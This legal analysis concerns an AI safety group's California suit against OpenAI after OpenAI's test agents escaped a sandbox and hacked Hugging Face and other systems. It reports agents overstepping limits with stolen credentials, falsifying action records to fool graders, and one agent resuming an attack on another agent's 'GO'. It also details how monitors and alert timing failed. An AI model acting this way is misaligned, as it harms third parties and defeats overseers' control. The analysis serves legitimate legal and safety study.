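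It is less certain that the breach threatened LASST's mission in the way the court meant. Evans quoted a federal ruling that an organization can't create an injury by paying to fix a problem "that otherwise would not affect the organization at all". Aetna's policy affected doctors the association existed to serve. LASST had no such connection with Hugging Face. But the court also counted the threat to public health, which the association had long worked to protect, and LASST can make the same argument about public safety and AI.

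Aetna argued that the association lost staff time because it chose to oppose the policy. The court answered that anyone could have foreseen that doctors would complain to their association and that it would try to help them. Nobody at Hugging Face seems to have asked LASST for help, but it is unsurprising that an AI safety group would respond when hundreds of AI agents broke into another company.

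### Whether the briefings were a diversion

OpenAI's most intuitive argument is that a group set up to warn people about dangerous AI loses nothing by doing so. Similarly, a newspaper doesn't lose its reporters' time when they cover a big story. LASST says on its fundraising page that it prides itself on being "practical and responsive", which suggests that reacting to events is part of its work.

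The appeals court in the Aetna case reasoned much as OpenAI does, and the Supreme Court reversed it. Opposing insurers' interference with doctors was one of the association's regular activities, but the time its staff spent on it still counted because they would otherwise have spent it on other useful work. To show a diversion of staff time, LASST therefore needs to identify the work its staff put aside. A biotechnology project that a lawyer postponed to prepare a briefing would be a good example.

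OpenAI has a better argument on a question the court in Evans left open, which is whether a group has standing when the only threat is to its advocacy. One federal appeals court had denied standing to a group whose "pure issue-advocacy" was all that was threatened, though it later expressed doubt about separating advocacy from other activities. The Evans court did not have to decide the question because the doctors' association was also providing a service to its members. LASST's briefings went to regulators, civil society and the public, so they look much more like pure advocacy.

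Much may depend on what LASST said in the briefings. The court looked for spending meant "to counteract" the effects of the misconduct. If LASST urged regulators to stop OpenAI from testing agents in this way, the briefings resemble the association's letter to its regulators. If LASST only explained what had happened, they were closer to commentary on an incident that was already over. Under the current California cases, LASST has the stronger position, provided it can show that it tried to change OpenAI's conduct and that some of its other work suffered.

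### Time spent on the lawsuit

LASST looks most vulnerable on the requirement that the time it spent be separate from the suit. The doctors' association began responding to Aetna about two years before it sued. OpenAI announced its role in the breach on 21 July, and LASST sued ten weeks later, on 29 September. LASST's lawyers must have spent part of those ten weeks preparing the complaint.

Money a plaintiff spends preparing a lawsuit does not give it standing to sue. In *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), a bail agency claimed standing based on what it had spent investigating an unlicensed competitor. An appeals court rejected the claim because the agency had spent the money gathering evidence for its lawsuit. LASST's complaint draws heavily on the reports that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August, and a lawyer who read them for a briefing could have used the same notes for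 the complaint. OpenAI will want to know whether work on the briefing or the complaint came first.

Whitmer's explanation of why LASST sued could also be used against it. Bot Mutiny reports that he told WIRED LASST went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that LASST wanted a lawsuit and needed a way into someone else's dispute. But the remark also fits a group that first tried briefing regulators and sued when nobody acted.

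Aetna warned the court about groups that would carry out "a brief stint of advocacy" and then sue whomever they liked. The court replied that it was "far from clear" that this would work for a group without an independent mission. LASST's advocacy was brief, with three briefings in ten weeks, but LASST does have an independent mission. It also doesn't need to show that all of its hours were separate from the lawsuit. A few hours on a briefing that it would have given anyway could be enough.

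LASST therefore has a good chance of surviving an early challenge, because a judge normally assumes at that point that the facts in the complaint are true. LASST faces a greater risk later, when OpenAI can ask for time records, calendars and emails. Aetna raised its challenge at that later stage.

### "Harm to the plaintiff" under AB 316

It is also uncertain whether AB 316 applies to LASST's unusual injury, because that law concerns harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents never touched LASST's computers. LASST can reply that the law refers to "harm" without limiting it to hacked computers or physical injury, and that it applies when a plaintiff has "alleged" that an AI caused the harm. The reasoning in the Aetna case also helps LASST. If a group's predictable decision to respond to an insurer's policy doesn't break the link between the policy and the group's lost hours, LASST's decision to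 respond to the agents need not break the link between the agents and its own lost hours.

That reasoning concerned a different law, however, and a court could accept LASST's standing but still find that AB 316 does not apply. Standing under Section 17204 depends on whether LASST lost something because of OpenAI's business practice, which includes decisions made by people, while AB 316 depends on whether an AI harmed the plaintiff.

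Even if LASST's lost time counts as harm under AB 316, the law may not bar the argument OpenAI most wants to make, which is that its agents, and not the company, entered Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI has little reason to argue that its agents autonomously cost LASST working hours, since that would concede that LASST suffered a loss. Read literally, AB 316 does not cover OpenAI's preferred argument, because the argument concerns access to a third party's computers rather than harm to the plaintiff. A judge might think this reading too narrow for a law meant to stop companies from blaming their AI. LASST could lose the dispute over AB 316 and still continue the suit, but losing on standing could end it.

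### Hunt v. OpenAI and the federal rules

An earlier attempt to restrain OpenAI shows how much the choice of court matters. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate living in Hawaii, sued in federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, Hunt argued that the products could irreparably harm Hawaii and the rest of the country.

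The US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed Hunt's complaint on 17 September 2025 for lack of standing. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge found that Hunt described possible harms, such as job losses and disruption to tourism, but did not show that they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. His expertise and years of advocacy did not give him standing. The judge also cited a 2024 case in which another federal court told people suing OpenAI over AI's risks to humanity that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

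Hunt could amend most of his claims, and he did so. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that on 9 October the judge ordered OpenAI to respond to a new request for an order against it. The September ruling therefore defeated the first version of Hunt's case but was not a final judgment.

Unlike Hunt, LASST can point to a past event and a specific loss, and it also faces different rules. The US Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that the court's order would help. Hunt failed on the last point as well, because other companies could keep offering similar AI systems in Hawaii. Proposition 64 borrowed the federal injury requirement but not the requirement that the order would help, so LASST need not prove that restraining OpenAI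 would repair its own loss. A federal plaintiff seeking an injunction must also show that future injury is likely, and the hours LASST's staff have already spent would not establish that.

California is stricter in one respect. A federal plaintiff can sometimes rely on a harm that isn't financial, but a private UCL plaintiff must have lost money or property.

The federal rules could still hurt LASST indirectly. Evans supported the Aetna decision with federal cases going back to *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which let a housing group sue over racial discrimination that had drained its resources. A year after the Aetna decision, the US Supreme Court read *Havens* narrowly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). It held that medical groups opposed to the rules on an abortion drug could not gain standing by spending money on research, public education and petitions against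 those rules. LASST's briefings look a lot like those activities, so it would probably lose on standing in federal court.

A San Francisco judge has to follow the California Supreme Court's decision, regardless of what has happened to the federal cases it relied on. On appeal, OpenAI could ask the California Supreme Court to reconsider, since Proposition 64 said that private plaintiffs should meet the federal injury standard. LASST would answer that the court found staff time to be a loss under California cases before it turned to the federal ones.

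## The wording of the requested order and what a judge must find to grant it

A judge could agree with LASST that OpenAI broke the law and still refuse the order. Under section 17203 of the UCL, courts "may" forbid unfair competition, and California courts use that power only to prevent future violations. The judge would also have to decide whether LASST's wording is clear enough to enforce and whether a court should supervise AI tests.

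### What LASST asks for

Lotz reports that LASST wants three prohibitions:

- **The access ban** would stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization.
- **The general ban** would stop it from "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices".
- **The public-harm ban** would stop it from "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public".

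LASST also asks for attorneys' fees and, as is standard, any other relief the judge thinks proper. The access ban is the request aimed at hacking, and its wording needs the closest reading.

#### Who the access ban would bind

The ban would apply to both defendants, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. In California, an order against an organization also binds the people it acts through, if they know about the order. In *Ross v. Superior Court* (1977), the California Supreme Court upheld contempt findings against county supervisors who had defied a welfare order directed at the state, because the county ran the program on the state's behalf. The ban would similarly bind OpenAI's engineers and managers who knew about it.

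According to Bot Mutiny, the order would ban unauthorized access by the defendants "themselves or through artificial intelligence agents that they develop, deploy, modify, or use". It would not bind the agents, since a court cannot punish software, but OpenAI could violate it through them. Three of the four verbs appear in AB 316, and LASST added "deploy".

The requested order would cover much more than OpenAI's own tests. "Develop" covers an agent that OpenAI built and a customer is running, and "use" covers another company's agent running at OpenAI. If a customer sent an OpenAI agent into a bank's servers without authorization, OpenAI would have developed that agent, and the word "knowingly" would be its main protection from the order.

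#### "Knowingly" and "causing to be accessed"

LASST took the word "knowingly" in its requested order from CDAFA, so proving a violation of the order would raise the same difficulty as proving what OpenAI knew in July. Agents could escape again next year, break into another company and be found a week later. If nobody at OpenAI knew of the break-in or deliberately avoided knowing, OpenAI probably would not have violated the access ban.

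How much the order forbids would largely depend on the ruling about OpenAI's conduct in July. If LASST wins on a broad reading of the statute, the judge might hold that OpenAI acted knowingly because it restarted the tests after learning that agents could escape. "Knowingly" would then presumably mean the same thing in the order, so another reckless restart could violate it.

The phrase "causing to be accessed" would cover OpenAI even if a court thinks the agents, not the company, accessed the other computer. The requested order has no equivalent ban on taking data or introducing a contaminant, which are offenses under CDAFA. This probably matters little, because an agent usually has to access a computer before it can do either.

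#### "Without authorization"

CDAFA uses the phrase "without permission", while the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, uses "authorization". Courts have not always treated the two terms as equivalent.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The US Supreme Court held that he had not violated the federal law, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a federal appeals court said that someone could violate CDAFA by logging in with a valid password and then misusing the data. If a judge gives "authorization" its federal meaning, the order might not cover an agent that misuses a login it was properly given. The July agents used other people's credentials, so their access would be unauthorized under either meaning.

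The word "authorization" also leaves open whose permission counts. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook's users had agreed to let Power Ventures collect their data, but that was not enough once Facebook had objected. The same problem could arise when a customer sends an agent to a website.

The ban also doesn't specify whose computers it protects. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI sued over AI agents’ alleged hack of Hugging Face*, describes the order as covering third-party systems, but Bot Mutiny quotes the text as "any computers". Read literally, that could include OpenAI's own package server, which agents took over in June. OpenAI would reply that a company can't break into its own computers, and a judge would probably agree. Adding a few words to limit the ban to computers owned by others would remove the ambiguity.

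#### What the order leaves out

Under the wording that Bot Mutiny and Lotz quote, OpenAI could decide how to keep its agents out of other people's computers. The wording doesn't require any specific safeguard, such as classifiers, a better sandbox, round-the-clock monitoring or an outside audit, and it doesn't pause any testing.

Bot Mutiny reports that on 28 September, the day before LASST sued, Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Unlike the order LASST seeks, this one would impose a particular safeguard, whether or not the models harmed anyone.

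The three prohibitions would require changes to OpenAI's development practices only indirectly. Sunil writes that LASST's suit also seeks to require changes to unsafe development practices, but Whitmer described the request more accurately when he told Lotz he hoped an injunction would "incentivize" OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. The judge could go further, because section 17203 allows whatever orders "may be necessary to prevent" unfair competition.

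### Whether it is likely to happen again

Because an injunction is meant to prevent future misconduct rather than punish the past, California courts want evidence that the conduct will probably continue or recur, even though section 17203 applies to anyone who "has engaged" in unfair competition. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), an appeals court rejected a request for a UCL injunction over alleged manipulation of the state's electricity market because the plaintiff had not shown a threat of continuing misconduct. In *Scripps Health v. Marin* (1999), another appeals court overturned an order protecting hospital staff from a patient's relative because one violent incident did not show that he would probably be violent again.

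OpenAI would like a judge to see July as a single incident of that kind. LASST argues, according to Constantin, that the agents will likely break out again unless the court steps in. It points to other incidents that became public after July:

- In May, agents attacked RubyGems.
- Agents also targeted Australian government websites. Bot Mutiny identifies one as a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and dates the access to June. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs describe unauthorized access to a government healthcare database, apparently the same episode.

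The plaintiffs in that November suit also say an OpenAI agent tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. They cite a *New York Times* report of 23 September that OpenAI's AI had tried, without prompting, to breach four targets besides Hugging Face.

These incidents make it hard to treat the July incident as isolated. Agents attacked at least two separate targets in the two months before it, and apparently got into the one in Australia. But both attacks came before the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident, so while they show that OpenAI had a problem in May and June, they are weaker evidence that it will have one in 2027.

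In July, OpenAI repaired its test environment, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's fixes can fail, and a judge who knew about it might hesitate to accept an assurance that OpenAI has now dealt with the problem.

Incidents at other companies are less useful to LASST because a judge deciding whether to restrain OpenAI needs evidence about OpenAI. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behavior by agents, but that count may include many cases that were not problematic, and OpenAI was not the only company investigating. Two more examples in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, a false tip to Philadelphia police and a bypassed paywall on Georgia's vote-count data, involved Anthropic's models. These examples suggest that autonomous agents often exceed their instructions, whoever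 makes them.

#### OpenAI's reply that it has changed

OpenAI says it has acted since the breach. It has stopped using the research model that did most of the damage, for example.

A judge can still grant an injunction after a defendant stops the conduct, because otherwise the defendant could stop when sued and start again when the case ended. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the government brought an antitrust case against a man who sat on the boards of competing companies, and he then resigned from those boards. The US Supreme Court held that his resignation did not end the case. But it upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction, because the government had to show more than a "mere possibility" of another violation. The Court told judges to consider whether the defendant's promise was sincere, how effectively the conduct had stopped and what the past violations were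 like.

OpenAI would have a strong case on sincerity, because it has no reason to want its agents inside Hugging Face and the breach embarrassed it. Effectiveness is harder to show. The director gave up his seats, but OpenAI can't simply give up the activity that led to the breach, because it will go on training capable agents and will need to know how well they can hack.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra could help either side. Sunil reports that the company canceled the release in late September after internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some areas but did not meet the standard for "scope and authorization" or for how it told users about its work. OpenAI can cite the decision as evidence that it now holds back models that exceed their authority. LASST can answer that OpenAI's newest model still had trouble staying within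 its authority two months after the breach, and that canceling a release does not reduce the risks of testing a model internally.

LASST has to prove that *knowing* unauthorized access is likely to recur. It probably has enough evidence to show that OpenAI's agents may escape again, but that doesn't establish knowledge. If what happened in July was unlawful because OpenAI ignored signs of danger, LASST has to show that OpenAI will probably ignore them again, and the company is surely watching more closely now than it was in June. The unfairness claim avoids this problem because it challenges the practice of testing dangerous agents without adequate containment, which could easily continue without anyone at OpenAI knowing of a particular break-in.

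### Whether the wording is definite enough

A person can be fined or jailed for disobeying an injunction, so the order has to make clear what it forbids. Courts are especially wary of orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. The US Supreme Court gave the leading explanation in *NLRB v. Express Publishing* (1941). After a newspaper publisher refused to bargain with a union, a federal labor agency ordered it not to interfere with its workers' legal rights "in any manner". The Court narrowed the order, saying that one violation of a statute does not justify an order to obey the whole statute, because that would expose the defendant to contempt for later violations unlike the first. California courts apply much the same principle.

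Courts do not require an injunction to be perfectly precise. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the city of San Jose had obtained an injunction against gang members who had taken over a neighborhood. The order barred them from appearing there in public with other members and from annoying or harassing residents who had complained. A lower court found these terms too vague, partly because a person might not know that a companion belonged to the gang. The California Supreme Court upheld them. It said the context made the words clear enough, and that the city would have to prove a defendant knew of the companion's membership before he could be punished.

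The access ban would probably survive a challenge to its wording. It closely follows CDAFA, so OpenAI could object that it is just an order to obey the law. But it covers one kind of act, the kind LASST accuses OpenAI of committing in July, and *Express Publishing* required that connection. The word "knowingly" also protects OpenAI from punishment for a break-in it didn't know about, much as the knowledge requirement protected the defendants in *Acuna*. The terms "authorization" and "any computers" are unclear, but a judge could fix that by defining them.

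The requested order is still unusually broad. After the appeals court's decision in *Power Ventures*, the trial judge barred Power Ventures from accessing Facebook's computers without Facebook's permission. That order protected one website whose owner had clearly objected, while LASST's would protect every computer in the world, including those of millions of owners who have never said what they allow an AI agent to do.

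**The general ban** would almost certainly fail as Lotz quotes it. Because the UCL borrows from nearly every other law, OpenAI could be held in contempt over unpaid overtime or a misleading advertisement, which is what the Supreme Court objected to in *Express Publishing*. The ban would have a better chance if LASST limited it to the practices described in the complaint, but it would then add little to the other two.

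**The public-harm ban** is narrower because it requires knowledge and a threat of serious harm. Its weak point is the word "unfair", which California's appeals courts define in three ways, making the ban hard for a company to obey. The ban also leaves open how likely the harm has to be and who decides. OpenAI might sincerely think a cyber evaluation makes the public safer, while LASST thinks it puts the public at risk.

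LASST's best authority for broad wording is *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949). A court had ordered a paper company to follow the federal wage laws, and the company then devised ways of underpaying its workers that the order did not specifically mention. The US Supreme Court held that the company could still be in contempt, and said that general orders are often necessary when a defendant has shown a tendency to break the law. LASST would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI, like the paper company, keeps finding ways around its obligations, but so far the evidence points more to poor containment than to evasion.

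A judge could fix the vagueness of the public-harm ban by naming the practice it forbids. For example, the order might forbid OpenAI to restart a cyber evaluation after agents escape until it has found and closed the route they used. That wording would be clear to OpenAI and would address what went wrong in the first week of July. It would also involve the judge in the details of how an AI company runs its tests, which some courts refuse to get into.

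### Whether a court should leave the matter to others

California judges may abstain from deciding a UCL claim even if the plaintiff might be right. They consider whether the order would require them to do a government agency's job or settle complex economic policy, and whether supervising the order would be too burdensome when a more effective remedy is available.

In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a resident sued a group of nursing homes for failing to provide the legal minimum of 3.2 hours of nursing care per patient per day. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because a judge would have had to work out which staff and which hours counted at each home, and then keep checking that the homes complied. The state's health department already had the job of enforcing the rule and the expertise to do it.

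*Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010) had the opposite outcome. Kaiser, a health insurer, allegedly refused to cover certain therapies for any child with autism, and a father argued that this broke a state law on mental health coverage. The trial judge abstained, partly to avoid making medical decisions about individual children. The appeals court reversed because the judge only had to decide whether a blanket refusal was legal, and courts ordinarily interpret statutes.

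The access ban looks more like *Arce*. Whether OpenAI knowingly accessed someone's computer without authorization is a question of fact and statutory meaning, and judges and juries decide hacking cases without an AI regulator. No California agency has a role in AI testing like the health department's role in nursing homes. SB 53, a state law in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain serious incidents, but it doesn't create a body to inspect their sandboxes.

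The unfairness claim is closer to *Alvarado*. To decide it, a judge might have to say how isolated a sandbox should be, how quickly someone should respond to an alert, and perhaps how much risk to outsiders is acceptable for the sake of better safety research. OpenAI could argue that these are policy choices for the legislature. It could also argue that the California Attorney General's later, separate suit, which seeks an injunction and civil penalties, offers a more effective remedy than LASST's. LASST's best answer is that the *Alvarado* court deferred to an existing agency, whereas here there may be no one to set the standard if the judge abstains.

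LASST therefore faces a difficult drafting choice. A short, general order avoids making the judge a regulator but may be too vague to enforce. Adding detail makes it clear what OpenAI must do, but also makes the judge more likely to abstain. This problem mainly affects the public-harm ban, because CDAFA already supplies a fairly specific rule for the access ban.

### A preliminary injunction

LASST's case could take years to reach judgment. OpenAI will test many models in that time, and will do so unrestrained unless LASST obtains a preliminary injunction. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Lotz mentions the complaint requesting one. Even if it does, LASST would still need to apply separately, with sworn evidence.

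In deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, California judges weigh how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the injunction than the defendant would with it. The California Supreme Court explained in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, though the plaintiff still needs some chance of winning.

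LASST's chance of winning depends heavily on proving what OpenAI knew, and at this stage LASST would not have OpenAI's internal messages. Waiting would also do LASST little harm. If agents break into another company before trial, LASST will lose some more staff time to briefings, but the other company will suffer the serious damage. LASST could argue that the judge should count the danger to everyone else. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a private plaintiff with standing can seek a UCL injunction to benefit the general public.

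Public officials can get a preliminary injunction more easily than LASST can. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a judge presumes that delay would harm the public more than the order would harm the defendant if a government body is seeking to stop a violation of a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win. In *People ex rel. Gascón v. HomeAdvisor* (2020), San Francisco's district attorney obtained a preliminary UCL injunction against misleading advertisements about the company's background checks on home-repair workers. LASST would not get that presumption and, unlike a public body, would normally have to post a bond to cover OpenAI's losses if the order turned out to be wrong.

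LASST's strongest argument would be that the access ban should burden OpenAI very little. No company has a legitimate interest in knowingly hacking other people's computers. If OpenAI replied that the order would disrupt its research, it would come close to admitting that the research can't be done without a serious risk of hacking someone. But OpenAI could say that even a groundless contempt accusation would be expensive, and that staff might drop useful tests to avoid one.

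An earlier San Francisco case against OpenAI involved much more direct harm to the plaintiff. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed in April for a woman suing as Jane Doe, names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions. He allegedly used it to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. Doe made an emergency application that month. Its outcome would be a poor guide to LASST's prospects, because someone whose stalker is still active can show how she herself could be harmed before trial, whereas LASST would be seeking protection for companies that nobody can yet identify.

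### What contempt would add

The access ban would prohibit hacking that is already illegal under CDAFA. If OpenAI is willing to break that law, whether it would obey the order depends on contempt, which is the finding that someone willfully disobeyed a court order and the punishment for it.

To hold OpenAI in contempt, a California court would need to find that the order was valid, that OpenAI knew about it and was able to comply, and that it willfully disobeyed. Because contempt can lead to jail, the accuser has to prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than LASST faces now. California's test is also stricter than the one for federal civil contempt, which the Supreme Court said in *McComb* doesn't require willfulness.

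The punishments are modest:

| Who acts | What they can seek if OpenAI disobeys |
|---|---|
| LASST, by filing a sworn statement with the court | A fine of up to $1,000 and up to five days in jail for each contempt, plus LASST's legal costs |
| The Attorney General or a local public prosecutor | A civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of a UCL injunction |
| A criminal prosecutor | A misdemeanor conviction for willful disobedience |

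A judge can't jail a company, but can jail an officer who knew about the order and willfully let the company break it. Hugging Face isn't a party to the case, so being the victim in July would not by itself allow it to enforce the order.

The penalty of up to $6,000 per violation could total very little or a great deal, depending on what counts as one violation. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about lies told by door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the California Supreme Court counted violations by the number of victims, not the number of lies. If the July attack were repeated, that approach might produce one violation and a maximum penalty of $6,000. Counting each of the 41 machines on which agents ran code would raise the maximum to $246,000. Counting all of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's timeline would raise it to about $105 million, though many of those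 actions were probably not separate break-ins.

The order would do little to raise the maximum punishment, because CDAFA's own penalties, which reach three years in prison for serious violations, are already heavier than those for contempt. It would mainly let LASST itself respond to a new breach, and more quickly, by going straight back to the judge who issued the order. LASST can't bring a criminal case under CDAFA, and without the injunction it would have to sue again and show that it had again lost money or property.

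The order would also make it harder for OpenAI's staff to treat a warning as routine. After the alert of 27 June, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. If a court had already forbidden OpenAI to cause unauthorized access, that alert would probably have gone to the company's lawyers, and anyone who then let the run continue would have had to explain the decision to a judge. Under the order, a manager who chose not to investigate an alert would be much closer to willful blindness than one who misjudged an alert in June 2026.

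The objection does hold for accidents. If agents escape through a flaw that nobody knew about and OpenAI stops them as soon as it finds out, the company has not willfully disobeyed the order. LASST would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt both knowledge, which the order's wording requires, and willfulness, which contempt requires. OpenAI could therefore suffer another breach much like the one in July without being held in contempt, unless the evidence of what its staff knew was considerably stronger than what has been made public so far.

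## What the order would demand of OpenAI's testing and deployment

The access ban does not specify any safeguards, and no court has ruled on what complying with such an order would require. The best guides are the July failures, OpenAI's repairs since then, and a federal appeals court's August decision about an AI shopping agent.

### What OpenAI has changed since July

OpenAI's technical report and a post from the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe how the company has responded to four failures:

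| What failed in July | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Isolation: agents got online through a server they shared | Removed that server from the research sandboxes and put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network controls |
| Safety classifiers: OpenAI had turned them off for the test | Still leaves them off when measuring how well a model can hack |
| Monitoring: no monitor read the agents' chains of thought during the test | Requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing |
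| Shutdown: staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June | Expects staff to pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

The new isolation addresses the direct cause of the breach. OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet indirectly as well as directly, and says it designs its systems on the assumption that any one part may fail. That is sensible, because the breach happened even though OpenAI had tested and validated the old sandbox. The work was unfinished in late August, when some research was slowly resuming under the new controls and some was still waiting for upgrades.

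OpenAI has a reason to leave the classifiers off, because they would have flagged the agents' ordinary work on ExploitGym as unsafe and defeated the purpose of the test. Other safeguards could be more useful. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software used in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI could probably use such a reviewer in cyber evaluations without spoiling the results, if the reviewer blocked only actions outside the assigned task.

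The monitoring is harder to judge. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from this breach, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would detect a different kind of escape.

The monitors also depend on agents' chains of thought reflecting their actual reasoning. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied were interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, though a future agent might be.

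#### How fast OpenAI would need to act

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, the staff it pages then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the agents could keep acting for an hour after the activity is detected.

A response within an hour would have prevented the worst of the July attack, because the agents took hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access. But it would not have protected Hugging Face's credentials. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first got a server to disclose confidential information at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and credentials were on the message board by 05:04, 26 minutes later. To be confident of obeying the access ban, OpenAI would therefore have to stop agents when they escape, before they start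 breaking into anything.

OpenAI would also have to know where its agents are running. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down. OpenAI then found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building a tool to halt tests across the company and working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

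#### Training agents to stop

OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It wants agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them.

An episode in July shows why the second of these matters. An agent had paused its attempt to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized that nobody had asked it to attack a real company. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued.

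The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* approves of parts of OpenAI's plan but complains that the company thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic". That criticism is fair if it means that better network controls won't make agents less inclined to bypass them. But the ordinary repairs probably matter most for obeying a court order, because OpenAI can check whether a sandbox has a route to the internet much more easily than whether an agent would use one.

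### What the outside assessors may examine

METR's August inquiry did not cover these repairs, so at first the public had only OpenAI's account of them. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups study its models' alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the groups as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

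Apollo Research has one of the broader assignments. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking at training, evaluations and the models OpenAI uses internally. They want to know whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Apollo may also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

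Transluce has a narrower job. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating).

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint, but he thinks the four groups are credible and is glad the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

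For LASST's purposes, what the reviews cover matters as much as the level of access. Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice bad behavior. Neither describes testing whether a sandbox can hold an agent, and the sandbox was the first thing to fail in July. A favorable report from either would therefore not show that OpenAI could obey the access ban.

The assessors have no role in LASST's requested order, but a bad report from them could become evidence of what OpenAI knew. If, for example, Apollo told OpenAI in January that its monitors miss certain escapes, and agents escaped that way in March, OpenAI would struggle to claim that nobody had suspected the problem.

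### Applying the access ban to four cases

How the ban would apply to particular situations is a matter of inference, since no judge has interpreted its wording.

#### An agent escapes from a sealed test and nobody notices

Suppose OpenAI runs a cyber evaluation in one of its new sandboxes. An agent finds an unknown flaw, gets online and uses a stolen password to enter a company's server. OpenAI learns about it a week later, when the company calls.

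The agent's access to the server was unauthorized, but its escape may not have been a violation in itself. When agents got online on 8 July, they first visited a public page for reporting software bugs. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which a federal appeals court held that collecting public data is not access "without authorization" under the federal hacking law.

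Even when anyone can reach a system, some uses of it may be unauthorized. In July, an agent found an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. The agent exploited a flaw to take full control of the container in which the application ran. The lack of a login could mean that the agent was authorized to use the application, but hardly to take it over.

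OpenAI probably would not have violated the ban in this case, because nobody there knew about the break-in. The answer would change if an alert had reached staff in time and they had ignored it, or if someone had turned off the monitoring to avoid finding out. Any access that continued after the company's call would be knowing if OpenAI knew the agents were inside someone else's server and left them running.

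Stopping the agents might not be enough either. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage and used it to regain administrator access to that server. OpenAI would have to find and remove any such material to be sure the access had ended.

#### OpenAI resumes the test after a warning

Now suppose OpenAI notices the escape before the agent harms any outside company. OpenAI repairs the sandbox and restarts the test, but another agent gets out by a different route and breaks into a server.

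The access is just as unauthorized as before, but OpenAI's ignorance is harder to excuse. OpenAI may still not know about the particular break-in, but it knows that its agents will leave a sandbox if they can, that the sandbox has failed once, and that a repair may miss other flaws. Whether this amounts to willful blindness would depend largely on what OpenAI did before restarting.

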